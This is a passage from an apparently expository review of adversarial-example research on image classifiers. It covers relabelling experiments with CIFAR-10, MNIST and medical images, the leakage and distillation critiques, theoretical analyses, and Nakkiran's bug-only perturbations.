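| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The second network mostly learned the visible rule and classified dogs as frogs when the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network. When they came from the standard network, it predicted the true class more than twice as often as the shifted one, and predicted neither on the remaining 40% of images.

Engstrom and colleagues read this as a measure of how strongly networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones. It does show such a preference in this dataset, but may overstate it for ordinary training. The attack takes 100 steps to make each image look as much like its target to the first network as the budget allows. An attacked dog image may therefore contain a stronger frog pattern than most real frog images do, while its visible features are no stronger than usual.

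Researchers have used CIFAR-10's test images for so many years that their choices of network and settings may suit those particular images. As a last check, Ilyas and colleagues therefore also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set that other researchers had collected in a similar way. The network trained on random labels scored 55% there, and the one trained on shifted labels scored 44%. Both results were higher than expected from the usual relationship between scores on the two test sets.

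This check matters more than usual because there is no clean way to tune the second network. Networks often perform best on new images some time before training ends, so researchers usually hold back part of the training data and stop when accuracy on that part peaks. Here the held-back images would have altered labels too. A network that called every dog "frog" would get a perfect score on held-back dog images from the shifted-label dataset, but that score would not measure its accuracy on real dogs. Stopping when accuracy on the true test set peaked would mean using the test labels to choose the network.

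Ilyas and colleagues therefore reported accuracy at the end of training, even if it had been higher earlier. This matters mainly for the networks trained on perturbations from the adversarially trained model, whose test accuracy declined during training. The same difficulty arises in choosing the learning rate and other settings, which they did by grid search (trying many combinations). They describe the CIFAR-10.1 test as a safeguard against having fitted such choices to the original test set.

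### Replications on small images

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in January 2026 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. The first result is almost the same as in 2019, and the second is ten points lower. Training settings could explain some of that gap. Ilyas and colleagues' search had selected training without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes) for the shifted-label dataset, while the 2026 paper's standard recipe includes it. When the 2026 paper instead used perturbations designed not to fool other networks, accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%, roughly chance. Nakkiran had found the same contrast in 2019, and there too a new network could learn from perturbations made with ordinary PGD.

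Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, covered more ground. They used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) as well as CIFAR-10, and they varied the kind of perturbation. One of their attacks could change only a few pixels, but by any amount: 10 pixels for digits, 35 for clothes and 150 for CIFAR-10. Their random targets always differed from the true class, which makes the random test slightly harder than the original. These are the accuracies on ordinary test images, where chance is 10%:

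| Perturbation and labels | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| L2, shifted | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| L-infinity, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| L-infinity, shifted | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| Few pixels, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Few pixels, shifted | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the shifted-label result is within a percentage point of the original, using the same L2 budget of 0.5 but a different network architecture. The L-infinity result is even higher, though its budget of 0.1 is well above the usual 8/255.

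The experiment clearly failed in some of the other cases. With shifted labels and few-pixel perturbations, the networks scored about 1% on digits and clothes, so far below chance that they must have learned the visible rule and called a 3 a "4". This is unsurprising, since the shape of a digit is very easy to learn and ten pixels add little signal by comparison. Kumano and colleagues suggest something similar about clothes, whose visible features cover much of the image.

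The MNIST results also show that random labels alone can be misleading. With L-infinity perturbations, the network scored 89.1% when trained with random labels and 10.3% with shifted ones. The perturbations carried information about the target class, but not enough to outweigh the visible digit.

Two other papers use the experiment as a measuring tool. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) treats the second network's accuracy as a measure of how much the first one relied on non-robust features. It links lower accuracy to thicker decision boundaries. A boundary is thicker when an input has to move further before the network's confidence shifts from one class to another. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) applies a version of the test to adversarial examples produced during adversarial training, and concludes that these contain non-robust features too. But it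 continues training the existing network instead of starting a new one. Good accuracy on ordinary images is therefore weaker evidence, because the network could already classify them before it saw any relabelled examples.

### Biomedical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (April 2026) ran the experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. They include tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound images. The study used 32 × 32 pixel versions and a WideResNet. It kept only the training images that the first network classified correctly, perturbed each one towards a random target class with 100 steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, then trained a new network on the perturbed images.

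The new networks' balanced accuracy was well above chance on all five datasets. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each class, so a network can't score well just by favouring the most common class. The new networks scored 59.24% on the tissue slides in PathMNIST, where chance is about 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays in PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. An adversarially trained network scored 83.68% on the same X-rays, about two points higher. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 raised accuracy slightly on some datasets and lowered it by more on others, but accuracy stayed well above chance.

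As the hypothesis predicts, the networks trained on relabelled images had almost no robustness. They and the ordinary networks got at most 0.04% of images right under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained networks got between 57% and 74% right.

The study also compared the networks on versions of the test images with noise, blur, altered contrast and other artificial damage. The networks trained on relabelled images fell to only slightly above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST, where they still did well. Ordinary networks lost a great deal of accuracy too. The adversarially trained networks started lower and usually held up better:

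| Dataset and test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, undamaged | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, damaged | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), undamaged | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, damaged | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The non-robust features in these images therefore seem useful mainly under the conditions in which the training data were collected. For a hospital with a different scanner, this limitation could matter more than the loss of ordinary accuracy. However, the study tested only artificial damage. It also didn't train the networks to handle that damage, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

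The conclusion that the new networks must have used non-robust features alone is too strong. The study used only random labels, so it can't rule out that traces of robust features account for part of the accuracy. The researchers also trained 32 versions of each new network with different settings and chose between them by accuracy on a separate validation set, which left the test set untouched. But if the validation images had their true labels, as seems likely, this procedure favoured settings that made the networks learn from the perturbations. That is a reasonable way to test whether a network *can* learn from them, but it is less suited to testing whether one ordinarily would.

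All the replications covered here that have published figures used small images and convolutional networks, the older family of image classifiers that includes ResNets and WideResNets. The biomedical researchers expect similar results with higher-resolution images and with vision transformers, the newer family, but they did not test either.

### What the perturbations contain

Kumano and colleagues also worked out, for a very simple network, why training on wrong labels can succeed. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and *N* training images *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with labels *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The network has one hidden layer, and the training images are nearly at right angles to one another, which means that no two are much alike, pixel for pixel. Earlier work had shown that such a network, after long enough training, classifies a new image *z* by the sign of

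*f*(*z*) = Σ λₙ *y*ₙ ⟨*x*ₙ, *z*⟩

where ⟨*x*ₙ, *z*⟩ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results, as a measure of their similarity. In effect, each training image votes for its own label, with more weight the more it resembles *z*. The λₙ are positive numbers that vary within a limited range.

The best attack on this classifier towards a target label *t*, with an L2 budget of ε, is to add

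ε · *t* · *S* / ‖*S*‖, where *S* = Σ λₙ *y*ₙ *x*ₙ

to the image. ‖*S*‖ is the L2 norm of *S*, and dividing by it keeps the change within the budget. The perturbation is a blend of the whole training set, with images of the target class added and images of the other class subtracted. A blend of thousands of pictures may well look like noise to a person, but it contains what the first network used to tell the classes apart.

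A second network trained on the attacked images, with their target labels *t*ₙ, then classifies *z* by the sign of a sum of two terms:

(weighted average of *t*ₙ ⟨*x*ₙ, *z*⟩) + ε · *f*(*z*) / ‖*S*‖

The first term comes from the visible images with their new labels. The second is the first network's output, scaled by the size of the perturbation. When the labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel out. For a test image that weakly resembles all the training images, the second term becomes larger than the first by a factor of about √*N*, so with enough training images the second network gives the same classification as the first. The exceptions are mainly test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

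Shifted labels are harder for the theory to explain. With only two classes, a shift reverses every label, so the votes in the first term no longer cancel and instead oppose the second term. Kumano and colleagues explain success in this case by assuming that the first network relied only on non-robust features, which is close to assuming what the experiment is supposed to show. The theory also requires a perturbation budget that shrinks as the training set grows, but real experiments don't shrink it. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), the same three researchers proved a related result for wide two-layer networks that holds for any data distribution.

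An experiment by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki limits the conclusions this kind of training can support. They trained a network on 1,000 samples of pure noise, each with 10,000 values and a random label. There was no pattern to discover, so the network memorised the samples. They then added perturbations from that network to 10,000 fresh samples of noise and trained a second network on the results. The second network classified 99% of the original 1,000 samples correctly, although it had never seen them. A network trained on the fresh noise without perturbations classified 50% of the original samples correctly.

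The perturbations had passed on the first network's memorised answers, which were true only of those samples. Perturbations can evidently carry whatever the first network has learned, including chance patterns in its training set. The CIFAR-10 test images are new to both networks, so at least some of the information the second network gets from the first must hold for ordinary photographs in general. High test accuracy does not show what that information is. It could consist of non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues propose, or partly of leaked robust ones. The whole process may be a form of distillation, in which the second network learns to imitate the first.

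## Leakage and distillation as other explanations of the relabelling result

An attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "cat" can use any feature that affects the network's output, including features people can see. The altered picture may therefore contain faint traces of ordinary cat features, such as a slight shift in colour, as well as any non-robust ones. If the second network learned from those traces, its accuracy on ordinary images would be poor evidence that non-robust features are predictive. Two of the Distill comments raise doubts of this kind. Goh suggests that robust features leak into the perturbations, and Wallace suggests that the second network is learning to imitate the first.

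### How a robust feature leaks

Engstrom and colleagues explain leakage with a feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 cannot come close to reversing it, so the feature is clearly robust. Suppose each image gets a random label, and the attack pushes the feature towards that label. A dog moves from −1 to −0.9 if its label is "cat" and to −1.1 if its label is "dog". A cat moves from 1 to 1.1 if its label is "cat" and to 0.9 if its label is "dog". The feature then averages +0.1 among images labelled "cat" and −0.1 among images labelled "dog".

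A network that picks up this slight tendency learns that positive values mean cat. The feature has its full strength in ordinary test images, so this rule classifies them all correctly. The second network has learned a robust feature from the perturbations, even though the attack barely changed that feature and every dog still looked like a dog.

Shifting the labels reverses the outcome. With two classes, every dog gets the label "cat" and moves to −0.9, while every cat gets the label "dog" and moves to 0.9, so the network learns that negative values mean cat and gets every test image wrong.

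More generally, suppose a feature averages *u* for cats and −*u* for dogs, and the attack can move it by ε. Its average agreement with a random label is then ε, however robust the feature is. Its average agreement with the shifted label is ε − *u*, which is positive only if ε is larger than *u*, the same condition an attack must meet to reverse the feature. So in this one-feature case, a model trained on shifted labels learns the right rule only if the feature is non-robust.

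### A test with ten provably robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy leaked features can provide on CIFAR-10. The features were the ten outputs of a linear classifier trained to be robust, each a weighted sum of the pixel values for one class. An exact formula gives the most an attack can change a weighted sum, so Goh could prove that the features were robust without relying on any particular attack. Under L2 changes of up to 0.25, each feature's average agreement with at least one class stayed at zero or above, and on at least 80% of test images, no such change could alter the classifier's prediction.

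Goh then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled dataset, using only these ten numbers per image as input. On ordinary test images, where guessing gets 10% right, the classifier trained with random labels got 23.5% right and the one trained with shifted labels got 6.81%.

Goh describes the first result as 23.5% "out of 88%" and the second as 6.81% "out of 44%", but these totals seem to come from different datasets. In the final table by Ilyas and colleagues, training with random labels gives 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, while the 44% matches the shifted-label result on CIFAR-10. Goh tested on CIFAR-10, so the 23.5% should be compared with 63.3%, unless that figure changed between versions of the paper. Leakage then looks more important than Goh's wording suggests, because 23.5% is more than a third of 63.3% but only about a quarter of 88%.

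The 23.5% is also a low estimate of the accuracy available from leaked features. A linear classifier computes only ten weighted sums of pixels, which cannot represent an ear or a wheel wherever it appears, and such classifiers do poorly on CIFAR-10 even with correct labels. Goh points out that non-linear features, for example from a robust deep network, might raise the figure. But the ResNet-50 in the original experiment may have made little use of the leaked robust features, since it could also learn from non-robust patterns.

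The test could have exaggerated the leakage, because Goh proved robustness for a budget of 0.25 but the attack that produced the datasets had a budget of 0.5. Some of the ten features might survive the smaller change but not the larger one, which would make them non-robust by the experiment's own standard. The shifted-label result suggests that this matters little. If the attack had reversed most of these features, the classifier trained on shifted labels should have done better than chance, but it did worse.

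The shifted-label dataset may still contain traces despite that below-chance score, because the much stronger visible features, paired with the wrong labels, outweigh them. The control in which an adversarially trained network made the perturbations gave similar scores of 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones.

Goh concluded that the random-label result should be interpreted with caution, but that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy with shifted labels. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the leakage in a footnote, though they call the amount small. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the random version still shows that PGD alters features in the data, and that networks can learn from labels that look meaningless to people. Both points are fair, but both could hold even if the features were robust. The evidence for non-robust features therefore comes mainly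 from the 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels, and much less from the higher accuracy with random labels. Later papers do not always make this distinction. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, for example, describes the randomly relabelled dataset as one where only non-robust features predict the label, which Goh's test contradicts.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, left the images unperturbed and changed only the labels. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, so that it still made many mistakes and got only 63.1% of test images right. Wallace then had it classify all 50,000 training images, discarded those it got right, and kept the other 18,768 with its wrong answers as their labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images got 49.7% of the ordinary test images right, although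 all its training labels were wrong.

Another of Wallace's experiments used two unrelated datasets. A network with 99.1% accuracy on MNIST digits classified the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing images with these labels reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace normalised the clothing images using the digits' mean and variance.

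Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation. In ordinary distillation, a new network learns to reproduce an existing network's outputs. In the relabelling experiment, the new network is trained only on the existing network's errors, but these also contain information about how that network classifies inputs. On this view, the perturbations in the original experiment are not necessary for learning.

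Wallace also trained a small network on 32 random points in a square, each randomly labelled as one of two classes, and the network learned all 32 labels. Wallace then attacked the points, kept the attacked versions that changed the network's answer, and trained a new network on them with the wrong answers as labels. The new network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, so the new network had probably recovered part of the original decision boundary.

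But as in Kumano and colleagues' random-noise demonstration, the labels were random and the test used the same points that the first network had memorised. The example therefore shows that attacked inputs can pass one network's decision boundary on to another, but not that they can pass on anything that holds for new data.

### What the second network copies

Engstrom and colleagues say distillation here could mean either that the second network copies the first one's weights or that it learns to use the same features. They rule out copied weights because networks with other architectures also learned from the relabelled images. The remaining possibility, that the networks use the same features, is what their own hypothesis proposes. They argue that in World 1 there would be no useful features to pass on.

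They interpret Wallace's results in the same way. A half-trained network may have learned that a green background suggests a frog, and so may classify a horse in a field as a frog. A new network trained on mistakes like this learns to associate green with frogs, and that association holds often enough to help on the test set.

This explanation is convincing, but it also shows why Wallace's objection matters. A large green background is a robust feature, so a network trained only on wrong labels can do well on ordinary images without having learned any non-robust features. The conclusion that the network learned non-robust features has to rest on how Ilyas and colleagues built their datasets.

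The datasets differ in where their labels came from. In Wallace's experiments the labels came from the first network, so they contain information about what it had learned. In the relabelled datasets, each target was set by a random draw or a fixed rule, independently of the network. Everything the second network learned from the first must therefore have come through the changed pixels. Wallace is right that learning from errors does not always need perturbations, but this experiment does, because a network trained on unperturbed images with shifted labels would learn to classify dogs as frogs.

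In a more serious version of the distillation argument, enough examples can determine a classifier completely. Suppose the attack exploited only bugs. The first network would still assign the given labels to the attacked images, since the attack was designed to make it do so. If those labelled images determined the first network's whole decision rule, the second network would learn the useful features along with the bugs, and would classify ordinary images well even in World 1.

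A linear classifier can be recovered from the labels it gives to random points, using only slightly more points than it has input dimensions. Engstrom and colleagues answer that neural networks are far more flexible. Their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, exceeds the size of the training set, so many different networks can fit the same examples. They also cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random inputs.

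The best evidence against distillation as a full explanation is Nakkiran's set of perturbations that did not fool other networks. The network used to make them agreed with those labels too, but new networks learned nothing useful from them. Agreement with the first network is evidently not enough, and distillation alone does not predict which perturbations a new network can learn from.

Kumano and colleagues provide further evidence from an experiment with a different purpose. They worried that a photograph of a frog labelled "horse" might happen to have a real horse in the background, so they also added perturbations to random noise. Networks trained on this noise scored 28% to 33% on ordinary MNIST digits and 26% to 30% on Fashion-MNIST, where chance is 10%. On CIFAR-10 they scored about 10%, compared with 77.1% for the same kind of L2 perturbation on photographs with random labels. Kumano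 and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for a network to learn features from it that work on photographs. Perturbing images towards their labels therefore did not reveal the first network's decision rule for every kind of starting image.

The noise experiment does not rule out Goh's kind of leakage, because the perturbation may contain traces of robust features. Those traces might even be easier for a network to use when no visible object competes with them.

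The two readings conflict less than they first seem to, because Wallace describes how information gets from one network to another, while Ilyas and colleagues describe what that information is. The experiment can reasonably be called distillation, provided that the term does not imply that the perturbations were incidental. The distillation reading also makes clear that the experiment examines the data only indirectly. It can reveal only features that one network had already learned and that the attack then wrote into the images.

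### Why learning from perturbations works in simple networks

In their first theory, Kumano and colleagues proved that this kind of copying happens in networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The proof assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another.

That last requirement is very strict. The cosine of the angle between two images measures how alike they are, with 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. For *N* images with the same L2 norm, the theorem requires every pair to have a cosine below 1/(3*N*), or about 0.000007 for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Two lists of 10,000 random numbers centred on zero typically have a cosine of about 0.01 or -0.01. In the researchers' demonstration, the second network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise samples, each made up of 10,000 numbers. The limit for that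 many samples is about 0.00003, which typical pairs exceed by a factor of about 300. The network still classified 99% of the original data correctly, so the effect clearly extends well beyond the cases that the theorem covers.

The attacked images must also be nearly at right angles to one another, which limits how much of the shared perturbation the attacker can add. With 50,000 images, each with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, the L2 budget can be at most about 0.14, but the relabelling experiment used 0.5.

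For perturbations added to noise, the guarantee covers any test image with a probability of at least 99.99%, provided that there are at least as many noise samples as original training images and that each sample has more values than the square of the number of noise samples. For 50,000 training images, that means more than 2.5 billion values per sample. At the practical scale of the demonstration, accuracy on the original data also rose with more samples and more values per sample. With 10,000 perturbed samples, it rose from 63% at 100 values per sample to 99% at 10,000. With 10,000 values per sample, it rose from 52% for one perturbed sample to 65% for 100 and 99% for 10,000.

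In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano and colleagues removed the right-angle condition and the limits on the budget and training time. The attack became an ordinary single gradient step. In exchange, the hidden layer has to be very wide. Training such a network hardly changes any individual weight, which researchers call lazy training. This is essentially the fixed-kernel regime that Tsilivis and Kempe studied. The argument, slightly simplified, has four steps:

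1. With the common ReLU activation, each hidden unit is either on or off for a given image. In a very wide network, training switches very few units, so their starting state is a good guide to their final one. Let Φ(*x*, *z*) be the share of units that are on for both image *x* and image *z*.
2. Each training image *x*ₖ, with label *y*ₖ of +1 or −1, then votes on how to classify a new image *z*. Apart from a small remainder, the first network goes by the sign of the average of *y*ₖ Φ(*x*ₖ, *z*) ⟨*x*ₖ, *z*⟩ over all *k*.
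3. An attack that pushes image *x*ₙ towards the target label *t*ₙ adds a multiple of *t*ₙ times the average of *y*ₖ Φ(*x*ₙ, *x*ₖ) *x*ₖ, again apart from a remainder. A single perturbation can therefore contain information about the whole training set.
4. When the second network trains on the attacked image, it multiplies the perturbation by the label *t*ₙ. The perturbation already contains *t*ₙ, and *t*ₙ × *t*ₙ is always 1, so all the perturbations teach the same lesson, whichever labels the draw produced. The visible images have no such link to their random labels, and their contributions mostly cancel.

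The second network is left with another vote over the original training images. Image *x*ₖ still contributes *y*ₖ⟨*x*ₖ, *z*⟩, where *y*ₖ is its original, correct label, but with a different positive weight. This weight is the average of Φ(*x*ₙ, *x*ₖ)Φ(*x*ₙ + δₙ, *z*) over all attacked images *x*ₙ, where δₙ is the perturbation of *x*ₙ.

The main theorem shows that the two networks will, with high probability, classify *z* in the same way if each network's vote is clear enough and the two votes have the same sign. If the budget grows in the usual way with image size, more pixels make the votes clearer while most of the thresholds stay the same. A larger budget, more images and longer training also help, but none is sufficient by itself. Perturbations on real images need a larger training set than perturbations alone, because the randomly labelled visible content adds interference.

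The requirement that the votes have the same sign is harder to interpret. It holds when *z* consistently resembles the images of one class and differs from those of the other. If *z* resembles only some images in each class, the different weights may give the two votes opposite signs.

The theorem also requires the number of hidden units to grow with the square of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, that square is about 9.4 million, before accounting for training time. This requirement, too, seems far stricter than necessary, since 100 hidden units were enough in an experiment on artificial data with 100 values per example.

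Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that deeper networks may behave differently. In their theory, the perturbation passes on pixel patterns taken directly from the training images, whereas deep networks learn more abstract features. Both theories also cover only two classes, so neither applies directly to the ten-class experiments.

The two papers present their results as support for the features hypothesis, but the theorems establish less. The wide-network theorem holds for any data distribution, including one with random labels, where no feature predicts the labels of new data. It proves only that the second network gives the same answers as the first, whatever those answers are based on. The first of the two papers explicitly leaves aside whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust. Mathematically, the theorems fit Wallace's account at least as well as that of Ilyas and colleagues.

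Shifted labels would separate the explanations better than random labels, but the theory is weakest for them. The main theorems assume random labels, although a more general version of the wide-network result allows any choice of labels. With two classes and shifted labels, the visible content of every training image pushes the classifier in the opposite direction from the perturbation. If every training image has equal weight in the first theory, the perturbations outweigh the visible content only when the budget ε exceeds half the distance between the average images of the two classes. This is the cat-and-dog condition, ε > *u*, which requires an attack that can reverse the feature separating the classes. The first theory always limits ε to values below that point, so it can explain success with shifted labels only by also assuming that standard networks rely on non-robust features.

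## Adversarial examples that carry no usable features

The relabelling experiments show that ordinary attacks alter patterns that help to classify real images, but not whether an attacker needs those patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran found that on CIFAR-10 an attacker doesn't need them. A search designed to avoid these patterns produced perturbations that fooled one network almost every time, yet a new network trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about ordinary images.

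### Fooling one network while ten others see the true class

Suppose an attacker uses PGD to make a network classify a picture of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so PGD may make the picture slightly bluer, which adds a feature that helps predict planes. PGD may also exploit a quirk of the network under attack. Nakkiran wanted to construct adversarial examples that exploit only such quirks and add no features that predict the target class.

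The method uses ten other networks as a check. At each step, the attacker changes the image so as to lower the sum

*L*(*f*, *x*′, plane) + average over *i* of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*′, dog)

where *x*′ is the altered image, *f* is the network under attack, *f*₁ to *f*₁₀ are the other ten, and *L* is a network's error on the given label. The first term falls as *f* becomes surer of "plane", and the second falls as the other ten become surer of "dog". Making the picture bluer lowers the first term but raises the second, so it gains the attacker little. A change that only *f* responds to lowers the first term at no cost.

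All eleven networks were ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack. The table gives the share of images that each network put in the attacker's target class:

| Perturbation | Attacked network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% |
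| Nakkiran's method, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Avoiding the other networks lowered the attack's success rate on its own target by at most one percentage point. Such perturbations must therefore be plentiful, at least at the budgets Nakkiran used (8/255 in L-infinity and 2.5 in L2).

In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) had already split ordinary perturbations into a part shared between networks and a part specific to one network. They attacked nine ResNet-18s at once to estimate the shared direction, then subtracted the component along that direction from the perturbation for a tenth network. The remainder fooled the tenth network on 60.2% of CIFAR-10 images but fresh ResNet-18s on only 20.3%. It was more than three times as long as the shared part (about 1.32 against 0.39). But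 length is a poor measure of effect, since an attack on the nine networks alone fooled the fresh ones 59.5% of the time.

### What a new network learns from them

Nakkiran next repeated the shifted-label experiment, in which dogs are labelled "frog", and scored the new networks against both true and shifted test labels. High accuracy on the shifted labels means that a network has learned from the visible content. The first row gives the original result for comparison:

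| Perturbations in the training set | True test labels | Shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues: PGD, L2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran: PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran: PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran's method, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbed images, labeled with the attack's target classes, learned those wrong labels, such as "frog" for dogs, and almost nothing else. When ordinary PGD produced the perturbations, the networks also learned some features that help classify unmodified images correctly, as in Ilyas et al. (2019).

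With the ordinary L-infinity attack, however, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues argued that if PGD leaked only a little non-robust information, the new network would still mostly follow the visible content, and they cited their own result as evidence that it does not. By that standard, this attack, with its 8/255 budget, leaked only a little. It still leaked some, because 23.7% is far above the 2.5% that Nakkiran's method gave at the same budget.

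The cause of the reversal is unclear. The different budgets may be part of it, but not in a simple way. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed. Both of Nakkiran's attacks could therefore make larger changes overall than the original one, yet the new network learned less from them. Among L-infinity attacks, a larger budget may help, since Kumano and colleagues got 51.5% on true labels with a budget of 0.1, about three times Nakkiran's. The experiments also differed in other ways. Nakkiran used a smaller network and took 10 attack steps where the original took 100, and Ilyas and colleagues had tuned their training settings to the altered dataset.

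The L2 budget of 2.5 also changes which features count as non-robust. Spread evenly, it moves every value by about 11.5/255, and some features that survive an L2 change of 0.5 would not survive one of 2.5.

Nakkiran's method may add dog features to the picture as well as leaving out frog ones, because the second term of the sum rewards any change that makes the ten other networks classify the picture more strongly as a dog. In the shifted-label dataset, extra dog features would strengthen the rule that dogs are labelled "frog", and could hide a weak frog signal. Random labels avoid this problem because they have no connection with the features of the true class. In the replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accuracy with random labels was close to chance, so the perturbations seem to contain hardly any usable features of their target class.

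Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result but said it does not contradict their thesis, since bugs and features can coexist. They also pointed out that networks learn nothing useful from the perturbations that fail to fool them, as expected if attacks transfer because networks share features.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no non-robust features in any intuitive sense, yet ordinary training on it produces a very fragile network. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all black (every value −1) or all white (every value +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. Each image is labelled by colour, but 10% of the labels are wrong.

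A classifier that checks whether the average value is above or below zero tells the colours apart perfectly, and no L-infinity change below 0.9 can make it fail. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each value by 0.01, a two-hundredth of the distance from black to white, then flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

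The network was robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility arose later, as it fitted the wrong labels on about 1,000 training images. To fit a white square labelled "black", the network must separate it from the correctly labelled white squares, and they differ only in their pixel noise. Two white squares are typically about 4.5 apart in L2 distance, while a white and a black square are about 111 apart, so the network has to change its answer over very short distances. The fragility requires pixel noise as well as wrong labels, because without pixel noise the correctly and wrongly labelled white squares would be identical and the network could not give them different answers.

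*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* had described the same mechanism in 2018. Once a classifier fits a mislabelled example, a small "basin" of wrongly classified points surrounds that example. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a theorem that applies to the squares. If the data lie in a few small balls, each containing a single class, and there are enough randomly mislabelled examples, any classifier that fits them all is vulnerable everywhere in those balls to an attack twice the balls' radius. All the white squares lie within 0.1 of pure white, so an attack of 0.2 can turn any white square into a mislabelled one from the training set. By their formula, about a hundred training images would be enough for 99% certainty.

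But Nakkiran's network failed at 0.01, a twentieth of that distance. The theorem holds for every classifier that fits the labels, so the rest of the fragility must come from *how* this network fits them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about real images. Paleka and Sanyal extended the theorem to essentially any distribution of data, but for the handwritten digits of MNIST the extended theorem would require something like 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, whereas label noise already does clear damage with 50,000. They suggest that networks tend to misclassify unnecessarily large regions around mislabelled examples. In their illustration, the data lie along a line and each misclassified region is T-shaped. The region is narrow where it meets the line, so test accuracy hardly suffers, but it widens just above the line, where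 a small perturbation can move correctly labelled points into it.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They made a dataset by adding pixel noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipping some of the labels. With little pixel noise, their network couldn't memorise the flipped labels and stayed robust. With more noise it memorised them, and in some cases it became much easier to attack while its ordinary test error stayed near zero. Adversarial training partly prevents this memorisation. On MNIST with 15% of the labels randomised, a standard network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 were randomised. Those 994 were only about a tenth of the randomised labels, and the network fitted the rest either by memorising them or because they happened to be correct.

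Label noise is probably a minor cause of fragility in ordinary image classifiers. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of them wrong, and these networks were almost as robust as ones trained on the standard labels. The same rate of uniformly random errors reduced robustness much more. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few close neighbours for an attacker to start from, while the errors in the black and white squares can affect any image. The squares prove that bugs can exist without non-robust features, but they are weak evidence of how many bugs a normal network has or where those bugs come from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible source, the interference that arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

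### Measuring the mix

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, uses four networks trained in the same way as the one under attack to measure how often ordinary attacks find bugs. The score for each successful attack is

JS(prediction for *x*, prediction for *x*′) / typical JS for two real images

Each prediction is averaged over the four networks, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of class probabilities. The two real images in the denominator come from the original class and the class the attacked network now predicts. Dividing by the distance between their predictions corrects for confidence, since a very confident ensemble gives large distances between any two classes. The method assumes that something is a feature of the data if all the networks respond to it and a bug if only one does.

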